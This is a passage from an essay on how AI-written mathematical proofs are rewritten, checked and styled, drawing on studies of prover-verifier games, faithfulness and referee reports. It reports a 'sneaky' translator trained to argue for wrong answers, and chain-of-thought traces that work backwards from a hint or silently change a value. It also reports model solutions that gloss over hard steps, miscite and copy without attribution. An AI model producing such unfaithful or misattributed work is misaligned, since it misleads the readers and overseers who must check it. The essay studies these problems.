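The legible, less accurate model gives readers a smaller but more reliable set of answers. Clearer writing can't make up the difference in size, because the model gets only 60 answers right.

The advantage also depends heavily on how much better readers get at catching errors. The legible model makes twice as many mistakes, so readers have to catch about 81% of them to match the accurate model's 12.2% error rate. If readers could catch 73% of the accurate model's errors instead of half, its error rate would also fall to 6.9%, and there would be no reason to give up accuracy.

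Readers who choose the legible model lose 18 correct answers and avoid six wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. A mistake in a bridge design easily does that much harm, but a wrong guess at a puzzle probably doesn't, especially if the reader can check it in a few seconds.

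## Solving freely and rewriting afterwards

A developer may be able to get both accuracy and legibility by letting a model solve the problem without restrictions on its reasoning, then having the same model or a second one rewrite the argument in conventional form. If most of the lost accuracy comes from restricting how a model reasons, as the format experiments suggest, this should avoid most of the loss. Developers could also change the conventions without retraining the solver, for example to suit a court instead of a journal.

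A rewrite can keep the answer but change the reasons for it. Whether that matters depends on what the reader wants to know.

### A game for training the rewriter

Kim and Lee adapted the prover-verifier game to train the rewriter separately. They first trained a solver only for correct answers and then left it unchanged. A translator model receives the problem and the solver's working, and writes a clean solution in one of two roles. In the faithful role it must keep the solver's answer, while in the sneaky role it must argue for a wrong answer and is given the correct one to avoid. A smaller verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the translator is trained to convince it in both roles.

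Kim and Lee prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. In practice, the translator writes four versions of each solution, and its reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a version is from the average, measured in standard deviations. For the faithful translator, the rewards look like this:

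| What the translator does | Solver was right | Solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer and scores 1.2 above average | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Keeps the answer and scores average or below | −2 | −2 |
| Changes the answer | −2 | −2 |

The translator gains nothing by correcting the solver. When the solver is wrong, a very convincing version receives a larger penalty than a mildly convincing one, but an unconvincing version receives the largest, because with only four versions no score can be as much as 2 above average. The reward therefore doesn't train the translator to expose the solver's mistake, which a reader would want a rewrite of a wrong solution to do.

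On 1,024 school arithmetic test problems, the translator's versions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for the ordinary game. The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, so it changed only about two answers.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the translator could reach 99.8% just by copying a number. The translator was another version of the old Llama 2 model, and no people judged its solutions. The ordinary prover could not reason before writing, and letting it reason privately first might have recovered much of the lost accuracy without a second model.

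One of Kim and Lee's sample problems shows what a translator can leave out. A librarian lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translator calculates 126 and then writes "Answer: 168" without showing the addition. The sneaky translator also calculates 126 but writes "Answer: 126 books". Kim and Lee praise the faithful version for getting straight to the point. But both versions show the same correct steps, so a reader can't tell which solution is right by checking them. The reader has to notice that an addition is missing and do it.

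### When a rewrite becomes a new proof

A rewriter can also replace part of an argument, as van Doorn, Li and Tang (2026) discovered while writing *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples*. Given $m$ different whole numbers and any open interval twice as long as the largest of them, the problem is to find how many of the numbers we can always match with a multiple inside the interval, using no multiple twice. The answer is $m$ or $2\sqrt m$ rounded up, whichever is smaller.

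GPT-5.4 Pro found the main strategy. To show that we can always match that many, the proof splits the interval into two halves and assigns each number a pair of its own multiples, one from each half. If $m$ numbers have $k$ multiples in the interval altogether, these can form at most $k^2/4$ such pairs. So if no two numbers share a pair, $k$ is at least $2\sqrt m$, and a standard theorem about matchings then gives a matching of the required size.

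The difficult case is an interval that starts at a multiple of the largest number. The proof then reserves the midpoint for the largest number, so any other number that divides the midpoint needs a different pair. Take the numbers 3, 6 and 15, and the interval from 0 to 30. The midpoint is 15, which 3 divides. Giving 3 the multiples on either side, 12 and 18, does not work because 6 already has those two. GPT-5.4 Pro's rule for this case also let two numbers share a pair, so this part of its proof was wrong.

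The researchers did not notice the flaw in the draft before they gave it to Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs. Aristotle produced a complete proof that the computer accepted. When the researchers later saw the flaw, they were confused, because the formal proof was already finished. They had to translate the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics to find out that Aristotle had used a different rule. In the example above, Aristotle's rule gives 3 the multiples 9 and 21.

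Aristotle's version proves the theorem, which the draft failed to do, so it was more useful here than a faithful translation would have been. But someone who read only the finished proof would have overestimated what GPT-5.4 Pro had worked out, and a developer who used that proof to score the solver would have rewarded it for a draft with a mistake in it.

### Trusting the theorem and trusting the model

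Philosophers of science distinguish how someone arrives at an idea from the grounds for accepting it. Hans Reichenbach called these the contexts of discovery and justification in 1938. A reader who wants to know whether the theorem about multiples is true needs only a justification, and can ignore which system produced each step.

How the model reached its answer matters to a reader who must decide whether to rely on its next answer, which nobody can check, or who is looking for signs of misconduct. A rewritten argument helps this reader only if it matches what the model did. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a valid trace, in which the reasoning is correct, and a faithful one, which reflects the information the model relied on. It proposes testing faithfulness by changing a step that should affect the answer and seeing whether the answer changes.

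Even the solver's own working may not faithfully describe how it reached its answer. According to *State over Tokens* (2025), a model's reasoning text can amount to a valid proof without describing the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects examples. In one, a model had a hint that the answer to a calculation was 4 and worked backwards to an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to it. In another, a model gave the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later used the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. A translator can reproduce text like this perfectly and still mislead the reader about how the model got its answer.

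Most readers don't check every step of a long proof and trust the author for the steps they skip. If the author changes the argument without saying so, it matters somewhat to these readers, even if they only care about the theorem.

In science, how a result was reached is often part of the evidence. If a model tries ten measures of the cough syrup's effect and the rewrite mentions only the one with a favorable result, the evidence will look stronger than it is. A rewriter of scientific results therefore has to keep the record of what the solver tried. A legal argument is closer to a proof in this respect, because an opponent can test the stated grounds regardless of the model's original reasoning.

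### Rewriting a proof in order to check it

A rewriter that repairs mistakes makes them harder to find. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tell a model to rewrite a proof in a stricter form without repairing anything. Their form divides the proof into small modules, as Lean does, but keeps ordinary mathematical language. Each module states its premises, conclusion and proof. Modules can use each other's conclusions, but not circularly. For research proofs, the instructions add that if the original asserts a step without giving a reason, the rewrite must do the same or give the proof as "None".

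A model then checks the modules one at a time. It is given a module's premises and the conclusions the module uses from others, which it takes as true, and decides whether the proof works. In one olympiad solution, an early result shows that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set could contain 1 and −2. The checker caught the error when it had the two statements side by side.

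Because the rewriter can introduce errors, the method has two safeguards. Before checking starts, a model compares the rewrite with the original and sends it back if any module overstates or understates the original or adds an argument. After checking, a model compares every reported error with the original and discards any that the rewrite introduced.

Barkallah and colleagues tested each safeguard on 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems. Removing the first made the results slightly worse. Without the second, the method did worse than asking a model to find the errors in the original. In this test, the final comparison also let the model report errors the checker had missed, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference. Still, anyone who finds an error in a rewritten proof should check that it is also in the original before blaming the author.

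Their hardest test used solutions from the First Proof trial. They left out one AI system, whose proofs each contained many errors, and any solution on which the human referees disagreed. That left 16 proofs, in which the referees had found 24 errors. A single run of the method found about 16 of these errors (66%), while a model that read the original proofs directly found about 13 (54%). Both approaches had about the same share of false alarms.

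GPT-5.5 decided whether each reported error matched one the referees had found. Barkallah and colleagues checked eight of the matches it had accepted for their method and disagreed with two. A lead of three errors is weak evidence if the scoring is that uncertain.

The method also did better than direct reading in larger tests. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, it found more of the known errors and raised fewer false alarms, but both approaches missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs. On the competition solutions, both found around 90% of the errors, and the method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof.

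Part of the benefit to an AI checker seems to come from the rewritten form itself, which states premises and conclusions explicitly. A model that read the whole rewritten proof at once, alongside the original steps, still did better than one that read only the original. Judging the original one step at a time, with the full solution for context, worked less well than the complete method. Barkallah and colleagues did not test whether the form also helps people.

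### Comparing two versions of an argument

Formal checking can't show whether a rewrite has kept the original argument, because two very different proofs of the same theorem will both pass. Tsafrir, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) built *ProofDiff* to help people compare the arguments. It turns each version into a map independently. The points on the map are definitions, statements and proofs or steps of proofs, each linked to the passage it came from. Arrows show which points rely on which.

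ProofDiff then proposes matches between the two maps, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1, and a person can correct them. Its instructions reserve scores of 0.75 and above for proofs that share a central method, since two proofs of the same result might otherwise look like a match. Tsafrir and colleagues tried it on four pairs of short AI-written proofs:

| Theorem | How the second proof differs | Matches proposed | Matches at 0.75 or above | Main proofs matched at that level |
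|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are infinitely many primes | New wording, same plan | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Mean value theorem | Shortened | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Cauchy–Schwarz inequality | Different method | 6 | 2 | No |
| The real numbers are uncountable | Different method | 6 | 2 | No |

For the mean value theorem, ProofDiff matched six separate parts of the detailed version to one short proof. Comparing the wording would have shown mostly deletions.

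Only the researchers judged these matches, and they present the examples as a demonstration, without estimating how often the tool makes mistakes. ProofDiff also doesn't determine whether either proof is correct. None of the pairs resembles the Erdős problem above, where the strategy stayed the same and one rule changed. ProofDiff's matching step compares descriptions of the points and ignores the arrows, so it might well match the faulty rule with its replacement. A reviewer who opened that match would at least see both passages.

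Readers can make such a comparison only if they have the solver's version. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that only ten of the proofs OpenAI released in October came with a summary of the model's attempts. Outsiders can still check the other proofs, but they can't tell how closely the manuscripts follow what the model did.

### Who pays for the rewriting

The computing is fairly cheap. Barkallah's method cost nine or ten times as much as direct reading, but with a small model each run still cost only about a dollar per research paper. People's time is more expensive. According to *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), producing a machine-checked proof with AI now takes about as much effort as writing a polished paper, so writing the paper is no longer a small part of the work.

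*Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026) says that turning an AI's Lean proof into a paper "is not a matter of reformatting", because the writers have to digest the code and reconstruct its ideas before they can explain them. Van Doorn and colleagues also found that the original proofs in their project were far too long, and cut them by about half.

Sometimes a volunteer rewrites a machine's proof for everyone interested in the subject. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) is a readable version of a Lean proof from an AI system that somebody else had operated. It connects the method to earlier work by Erdős and Carl Pomerance. It also includes a lemma that its own argument doesn't need, because the Lean file uses it. Pomerance then extended his own work to get similar results, and modified versions of the argument solved two more Erdős problems.

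Developers are better placed than readers to rewrite a solver's argument, because they have the solver's working and can do it once, before release. If they don't, each reader has to reconstruct the argument or wait for a volunteer.

The translator has to understand the solver, because a translator that can't follow a step may copy it, drop it or invent a reason for it. Kim and Lee trained both from the same base model, so they did not test a translator weaker than the solver. Barkallah's method gives the rewriter three attempts at a competition solution, or five at a research paper, and then checks the last version even if it is still unfaithful. If none of the five attempts at a paper produces text in the required format, that run reports no errors. A paper too tangled to rewrite would then look the same as a paper without errors, so reporting the failure as a warning would be safer.

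Developers could instead make the solver easier to follow. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes a method in which other models receive the first part of a solver's trace and try to finish it. The solver earns a higher reward when its trace is clear to them, and additional training on correct answers protects its accuracy. Accuracy and three measures of faithfulness improved on four sets of reasoning problems. Training the solver this way takes away some of its freedom, but it may be necessary if the translator would otherwise have to guess. A translator that still can't follow a step could write "None" in place of the proof, so readers know where the explanation is missing.

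## How model-written proofs depart from convention, and what changes them

The further a model's proof is from what mathematicians expect, the more work a rewriter has to do. Researchers have measured that distance by computer for proofs in English and in Lean, and expert referees assessed it in the First Proof trials. The referees' complaints are more serious than the measured differences because they concern steps and sources that a checker needs and can't find.

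### Euclid's propositions, proved again

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* compared three models' proofs of all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* with those in Thomas Heath's English translation. Claude Opus 4.6 proved the whole set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, the model received the statement and a list of what it could cite, which was Euclid's postulates, definitions and general principles plus the earlier propositions. It did not see Heath's proof, and had to write its own and list every item it used.

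The researchers measured the overlap between two of these lists by dividing the number of items that appear in both by the number of distinct items across the two. If one proof cites four items and another cites five, with three in common, there are six distinct items and the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5. The three Opus runs had an average overlap of about 0.68 with each other, but about 0.37 with Heath. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions, postulates and general principles, compared with 13% of Heath's.

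| Proofs | Citations per proof | Share citing earlier propositions | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heath's translation | 4 | 86.8% | 314 words |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | about 60% | 568 words |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | more than 10 | 59.6% | 702 words |
| GPT-6 Astra | more than 10 | 52.5% | 375 words |

The models also cited items from further back in the book. The average item Opus cited came 111 places earlier, compared with 86 for Heath, and a difference remained when the researchers counted only citations from one proposition to another.

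The AI proof of Proposition 18 of Book V and Heath's have no citations in common. The proposition is that if $a$ is to $b$ as $c$ is to $d$, then $a+b$ is to $b$ as $c+d$ is to $d$. Heath's proof is by contradiction and uses three earlier propositions. Suppose that $a+b$ is to $b$ as $c+d$ is to some magnitude $x$ other than $d$. Then $a$ is to $b$ as $c+d-x$ is to $x$, by Proposition 17, so $c+d-x$ is to $x$ as $c$ is to $d$, by Proposition 11. If $x$ is smaller than $d$, then $c+d-x$ is larger than $c$, so $x$ is larger than $d$ by Proposition 14, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out an $x$ larger than $d$.

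The AI proof goes back to Euclid's definition of proportion. By that definition, $a$ is to $b$ as $c$ is to $d$ if, for all whole numbers $m$ and $n$, comparing $ma$ with $nb$ always gives the same result (greater, equal or less) as comparing $mc$ with $nd$. In modern notation, a proof from the definition compares $m(a+b)$ with $nb$. If $n \le m$, then $m(a+b)$ is always greater than $nb$, and likewise $m(c+d)$ is greater than $nd$. If $n > m$, subtracting $mb$ from both sides leaves $ma$ to compare with $(n-m)b$. By assumption, this gives the same result as comparing $mc$ with $(n-m)d$, and so, after adding $md$ to both, the same result as comparing $m(c+d)$ with $nd$.

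A modern reader may well find the second argument easier. If so, it is an exception to the researchers' untested prediction that proofs which rely on distant results are harder to read. The second argument also avoids a gap that commentators noticed long ago, since Heath's version assumes that a suitable $x$ exists, which Euclid has not proved.

The overlap figures also exaggerate how differently the models argue. Opus cited about twice as many items as Heath, so even if it had cited everything he does, the overlap would have been only about 0.5. The editors who supplied most of Euclid's references often left out the obvious ones. An AI judge classified about 68% of the Opus proofs as following Heath's argument and differing only in how finely they cited, and about 27% as taking a different route. The rest cited exactly the same items. Two of the researchers checked every error the judge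 reported and a small sample of the different routes. When a model names the definition behind a step and Heath doesn't, the model is being stricter than he is about the convention of justifying each step.

The different routes are a real departure from convention, and Opus took one for 10% of the propositions with the shortest human proofs and 69% of those with the longest. In these proofs, nearly half of the items that only Opus cited were ones Heath's proof depends on indirectly, so the model was often rebuilding part of an established theorem it could have cited. If the trend continues in research mathematics, models will depart from convention most in the proofs that are hardest to check.

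It is unclear how unusual this is, because Heath is the only human baseline. The 0.68 comes from comparing one model with itself. A mathematician who proved the propositions again under the same rules might overlap with Heath no more than Opus did.

### Repetition and needless claims in Lean

Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, looked for similar differences in formal proofs. The AI proofs came mainly from 96 projects picked at random from OpenAI's public library. The main set of human proofs came from mathlib, Lean's central library, whose contributors review and polish each other's work. Two human research projects provided a second comparison.

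The main measure is what Aryal calls compression. A Lean proof can establish an intermediate claim, name it, and use it later. Suppose a claim takes 20 steps to prove and the rest of the proof uses it three times. If the writer names it, those 20 steps appear once, with a small overhead for the name. Otherwise they appear three times. Naming a claim that the proof uses only once makes the proof slightly longer.

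Aryal's program first expands each proof by replacing every use of a named claim with the claim's full proof. Let $S$ be the size of the result. Let $A$ be the size when the program puts back only those of the author's claims that save space, and $G$ the size when it names every repeated piece worth naming, whether or not the author did. The share of the available compression that a library achieves is

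$$\frac{\sum \log_2 (S/A)}{\sum \log_2 (S/G)},$$

with both sums taken over all its proofs. For a single proof with $S=800$, $A=400$ and $G=200$, the share is $1/2$.

| Library | All proofs | Proofs without automation |
|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% |

The last column leaves out proofs that call automated commands. These commands generate long, repetitive passages that no author could tidy up, and OpenAI's proofs call them about five times as often as mathlib's do. They explain only part of the gap.

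OpenAI's proofs also contain more intermediate claims that don't shorten the proof. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs are longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of mathlib's proofs and 26% of the human research proofs.

These percentages make the difference sound larger than it is, because few proofs in any of the libraries contain much repetition. After the useless claims are removed, naming every repeated piece would shorten OpenAI's proofs by only about 5% and mathlib's by less than 1%, by Aryal's averages. The program also counts only exact repeats, so it would miss a general lemma that an author applies to several different cases, which is probably the more important kind of reuse.

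A shorter proof isn't always easier to check, either. Proofs in mathlib use about three quarters of their intermediate claims only once, so human authors evidently include those claims for some reason other than reuse, such as showing the reader how far the argument has progressed. Barkallah's rewritten proofs deliberately use modules for a similar purpose. Aryal's measure can't distinguish steps that help the reader follow the proof from unnecessary ones.

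Aryal also measured how well a small language model trained on mathlib's source text could predict Lean code, in bits per token (a token is a short piece of text), with higher scores for less predictable code. Mathlib scored 5.15, human research code 6.67 and OpenAI's library 7.00. But the parts of the human projects that people had written to contribute to mathlib also scored 5.15. People follow mathlib's conventions when they want their work accepted there, and otherwise they depart from them nearly as much as OpenAI's model did. The names of lemmas, hypotheses and definitions accounted for about three quarters of the gap between OpenAI's library and mathlib, and a developer could probably change those names without changing the reasoning.

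### What the referees objected to

Referees can say whether a departure matters to someone checking a proof. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed complaints. The trial, which Tao also describes, tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call AI models many times to plan, write and check an answer. Two or three experts refereed each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had produced it.

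A recurring complaint was that solutions covered the routine parts meticulously and glossed over the hardest steps. Some asserted that a key claim follows from "standard arguments", and some cited papers that don't contain the cited result. Several solutions to one problem followed an earlier paper by the problem's author, in places line by line, and reused its terminology and even its labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a human who submitted this would have been flagged for plagiarism.

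The missing citation is unfair to the original author and makes more work for the referee, who has to check the whole proof instead of comparing it with the published one and concentrating on the changes. Harvard FAS quotes Abouzaid as saying that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

The complaint that models gloss over hard steps seems at odds with the Euclid result, where models justified more than the human text did. The difference in tasks probably explains this. Euclid's propositions are easy for current models, and the instructions required a list of every item used. On a research problem, a model may not know how to prove the hard step and may write a phrase like "standard arguments" instead. If so, the fault is in the mathematics as well as the writing, and learning better style alone would not enable the model to prove the step.

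In their summary, Abouzaid and colleagues don't count how many solutions had each fault, and the referees gave each solution a single overall rating. For the third batch, in October 2026, about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal mathematics, also treats correctness, exposition and attribution as different demands on a research claim.

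Two of the five systems make a useful comparison. One was GPT-6 Astra, with a single prompt. The other was ProofCouncil, an academic harness that uses Astra along with other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. First Proof (2026) reports these results in its announcement:

| | GPT-6 Astra | ProofCouncil |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Solutions with adequate citations | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
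| Total cost | $36 | $1,888 |

At least three of Astra's correct solutions and at least two of ProofCouncil's must have had inadequate citations. ProofCouncil was the best system in the trial, but a third of its responses received negative average scores for exposition. The announcement gives no matching figure for Astra, so it doesn't show whether the harness made the writing clearer.

OpenAI's model and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems than in June. First Proof says that the leading models now cite the literature substantially better, but that their exposition is still generally weak. The third batch had different problems and a different scoring system, so the two sets of results give only a rough idea of the trend.

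### Asking for a different style

The simplest way to change a model's style is to ask it to. The Euclid study told GPT-6 Astra to prefer mature, previously proved propositions to foundations, and reran all 465 propositions. The effect was 0.047 standard deviations, and statisticians usually call 0.2 small. Giving the model a separate table for looking up theorem statements from earlier books worked slightly better. This moved its citations towards Heath's by about 0.2 standard deviations, but 42% to 48% still went to foundations.

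Instructions worked better in Kim's experiments on scientific writing, where a specific rule restored most of the missing qualifications. Kim's rule governed what the model put in a sentence after finishing the analysis, while the Euclid instruction was meant to change which argument the model found. That difference may be why the Euclid instruction failed, although nobody has tested both kinds of instruction on the same proofs. It would be worth asking a model, once its proof is complete, to replace each passage that re-proves a theorem with the theorem itself.

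A harness can do this kind of work in a later pass, for example by having one model look up every reference in another's draft. In the third batch, web search alone doesn't explain ProofCouncil's better citations, because *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Astra had it too. But the two systems differ in several ways, including their models, and the comparison is small. Even if ProofCouncil did better on three problems and worse on none, three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way a quarter of the time.

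Other harnesses have done less well. In the second batch, they tried to check citations, but the referees still found many failures. In the third, a harness called MerLean, which also used Astra, got four problems right, three fewer than Astra alone. ProofCouncil's extra calls cost about fifty times as much as Astra's single attempts. That is a small expense if it saves a specialist referee several days, but it is a lot to spend on every draft.

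### What graders reward in training

Training could change a model's habits more cheaply, since a developer pays for it once. Rewarding correct final answers doesn't work for problems that ask for a proof, because there may be no final answer to check. Developers now grade whole proofs, usually with another model. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) explain how they did this with Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from Nvidia. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, where a gold medal required 29.

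Moshkov and colleagues trained two specialist versions of Nemotron. The first learned to imitate proofs and revisions that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written for nearly 16,000 competition problems, along with AI graders' reports on them. For the second, Nemotron made 16 attempts at each problem, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring proofs more likely. They chose 9,597 problems that Nemotron had solved in one to three of four earlier attempts, so that most would produce both good and bad proofs. The reward largely follows the design of DeepSeekMath-V2, an earlier system that also learned from graded proofs.

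The prompts for writing proofs include the grading rubric:

| Score | What the proof is like |
|---|---|
| 1 | Completely correct, with every step carried out properly and shown clearly |
| 0.5 | Correct in general, with minor errors or some details missing |
| 0 | Fatal errors, severe omissions, or an answer to a different problem |

This covers one part of exposition. A proof that skips a hard step should lose marks, which gives the model a reason to avoid what the First Proof referees complained about. But the rubric doesn't score exposition separately, so a proof gains nothing from an overview, a sensible order or familiar notation, and a tedious one can get full marks if every step is there. Under the main prompt, a solution should also be "exceptionally comprehensive and easy-to-follow", but the rubric mostly measures comprehensiveness. The only other style preference applies after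 training, when the system chooses what to submit and breaks ties in favour of the shorter proof.

The rubric works against the usual citation convention. A solution that relies on a result from a paper can't score 1 unless it also proves that result. This makes sense in a competition, and it stops a model from winning marks by citing a theorem that doesn't exist. In research, however, mathematicians cite a theorem so that nobody has to read its proof again.

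Suppose a model writes four correct proofs. Two cite a published theorem and two prove it again. Under this rubric the scores might be 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so GRPO would give −1 to each proof that cites the theorem and +1 to each of the others. Training would discourage a proper citation as strongly as it discouraged a wrong answer in the earlier example. A rule like this could produce the habit, seen in the Euclid study, of building from foundations. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic or OpenAI uses such a rule.

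The AI graders are strict but still make mistakes. While searching for a solution, the Olympiad system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments from two versions of Nemotron gave it full marks. Moshkov and colleagues tested this panel on 300 proofs, many of them hard to judge, using three models from other companies as the reference. The panel accepted about 1% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 81% of the correct ones. One proof it accepted rested on an invalid symmetry argument and deserved no marks. At the Olympiad, AI graders gave the system about two points more in total than the official graders did, and the whole difference came from two problems on which the official graders gave one point each.

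Graders that miss the same mathematical errors could also miss the same problems with clarity. A model may be able to follow a proof that a human reader can't, so before training on a model's exposition scores, developers would need to compare them with scores given by people.

The choice of training examples also affects how a model writes proofs. Nemotron's first specialist was trained on proofs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it would have learned that model's writing habits along with its mathematics. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* suggests training on human-written proofs instead, or rewarding a preference for citing established results, but tests neither.

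Developers could start with First Proof's published referee reports, which Barkallah's team used to test error-finding. The third batch adds human scores for exposition and attribution on about 45 solutions. That is far too few to train a model on, but enough to check whether an AI grader's scores roughly match experts' judgments of which proofs are clear and which give proper credit.

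## Whether conventional form exposes errors or hides them

A well-written proof can still be wrong. Conventional form is useful for checking only if it helps readers catch more errors, and a model that has learned to imitate the form could make its errors harder to see.

One danger is that readers treat good form as evidence of correctness. Suppose half of all submitted proofs are correct, and that 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones give a reason for every step. A proof that gives every reason then has a 75% chance of being correct. If models learn to give every reason in 90% of their wrong proofs too, the chance drops to 50%, and a reader who hasn't noticed the change will trust those proofs too much. On the other hand, a reason specific enough to test may lead the reader to the mistake.

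### How mathematicians check a short proof

Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they decided whether six short proofs were valid:

| Proof | Mathematicians who accepted it | Students who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| If $n^2$ is a multiple of 3, so is $n$ (muddled algebra) | 0 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
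| Same theorem (assumes what it should prove) | 0 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 (a false step) | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |
| Multiple-of-3 theorem again (by cases) | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| Multiple-of-3 theorem again (a reason missing) | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
| The integral of $1/x$ is $\ln x + c$ (by taking a limit) | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |

The first three have clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected them every time, while the students accepted them about half the time.

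The proof about primes is conventional in form, and its theorem is true, so a reader can't detect the mistake from the conclusion. The proof supposes that only finitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, multiplies them together and adds 4. The result also leaves remainder 1. The proof then claims that every number with this remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. Because the writer stated this claim in full, a reader could refute it by trying small numbers. It holds for 5 but fails for 9, whose only prime factor is 3.

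The mathematicians disagreed about the other three. One of these proofs goes straight from "$n \times n$ is a multiple of 3" to "$n$ is a multiple of 3", which follows because 3 is prime. The same step would fail with 4 in place of 3, since $2 \times 2$ is a multiple of 4 and 2 isn't. Some of the five who accepted the proof may have supplied the missing reason themselves. Five others rejected the proof by cases, which earlier researchers had called "The Real Thing". One of them complained that the writer had most of the ingredients but put them in the wrong order and didn't explain them. Poor writing can therefore lead an expert to reject a correct argument, which is a failure of completeness.

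The eye movements suggest that the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reasons connecting one line to the next. The mathematicians shifted their gaze between lines 78.8 times per proof, compared with 53.3 for the students, and most of the extra shifts were back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the primes proof, they looked back and forth much more where a line needed an unstated reason than where it didn't. The students showed a smaller difference and spent proportionately more of their time on formulae. Inglis and Alcock suggest that writers could state more of these reasons, so that readers only have to judge them. They also warn that readers with nothing left to work out may pay less attention, but they tested neither idea.

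Asking mathematicians which form helps them wouldn't settle this, because they don't always know how they read. Many say they skim a proof for its structure first. In this study, the mathematicians spent on average half their reading time before reaching the last line, and one who said she usually skimmed had not skimmed. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) found no skimming of research papers either.

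In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 mathematicians about a single calculus argument and again found substantial disagreement. Those who accepted the argument usually kept their verdict after seeing an objection from other mathematicians, so they had probably not just overlooked the problem. In *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) found that 94 mathematicians largely agreed about typical proofs but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. Together, these studies suggest that experts agree about plain errors but differ about how much a writer may leave out. An experiment on writing style should therefore count the false steps that readers miss, and not treat every split verdict as a mistake.

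*The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof* describes interviews in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments, supposedly by fellow mathematicians or by undergraduates. Their evaluations of identical arguments changed with the supposed author. A model's professional style might influence readers in a similar way, though the interviews didn't test that.

Mathematicians seem to agree more about whether a proof explains its result. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of one proposition and found extremely close agreement. Developers could probably get consistent expert scores for how well a proof explains its result, but a high score wouldn't mean that anyone had checked the proof.

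### What journal reviewers miss

Researchers have measured error detection more directly in medicine. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30%. Short training courses made little difference. A later Cochrane review of ten studies also concludes that training may help reviewers detect errors only slightly better.

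The experiment shows that reviewers can miss most of the major errors in papers written for a medical journal. It can't show how much the usual format contributed to this, because nobody reviewed the same papers in a different format.

Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, which a methods section should cover and which has a well-known right answer. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Reviewers were worse at noticing errors about the study's context. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* cites another experiment, with a fictitious manuscript, in which 68% of reviewers didn't realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. To notice that, a reviewer has to compare two sections, each of which may look fine on its own.

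Conventions may therefore help more with errors inside one step or section than with errors that come from how several parts combine. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem fits this pattern, because each of his colour swaps was valid by itself.

### Lamport's numbered steps

In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* (2011), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport describes a form of proof he designed to make errors easier to find. The writer numbers every step, gives each step its own proof, and names the facts that proof uses. If a step needs a longer proof, the writer divides that proof into numbered steps of its own, which a reader can skip. The last step must establish what the writer set out to prove.

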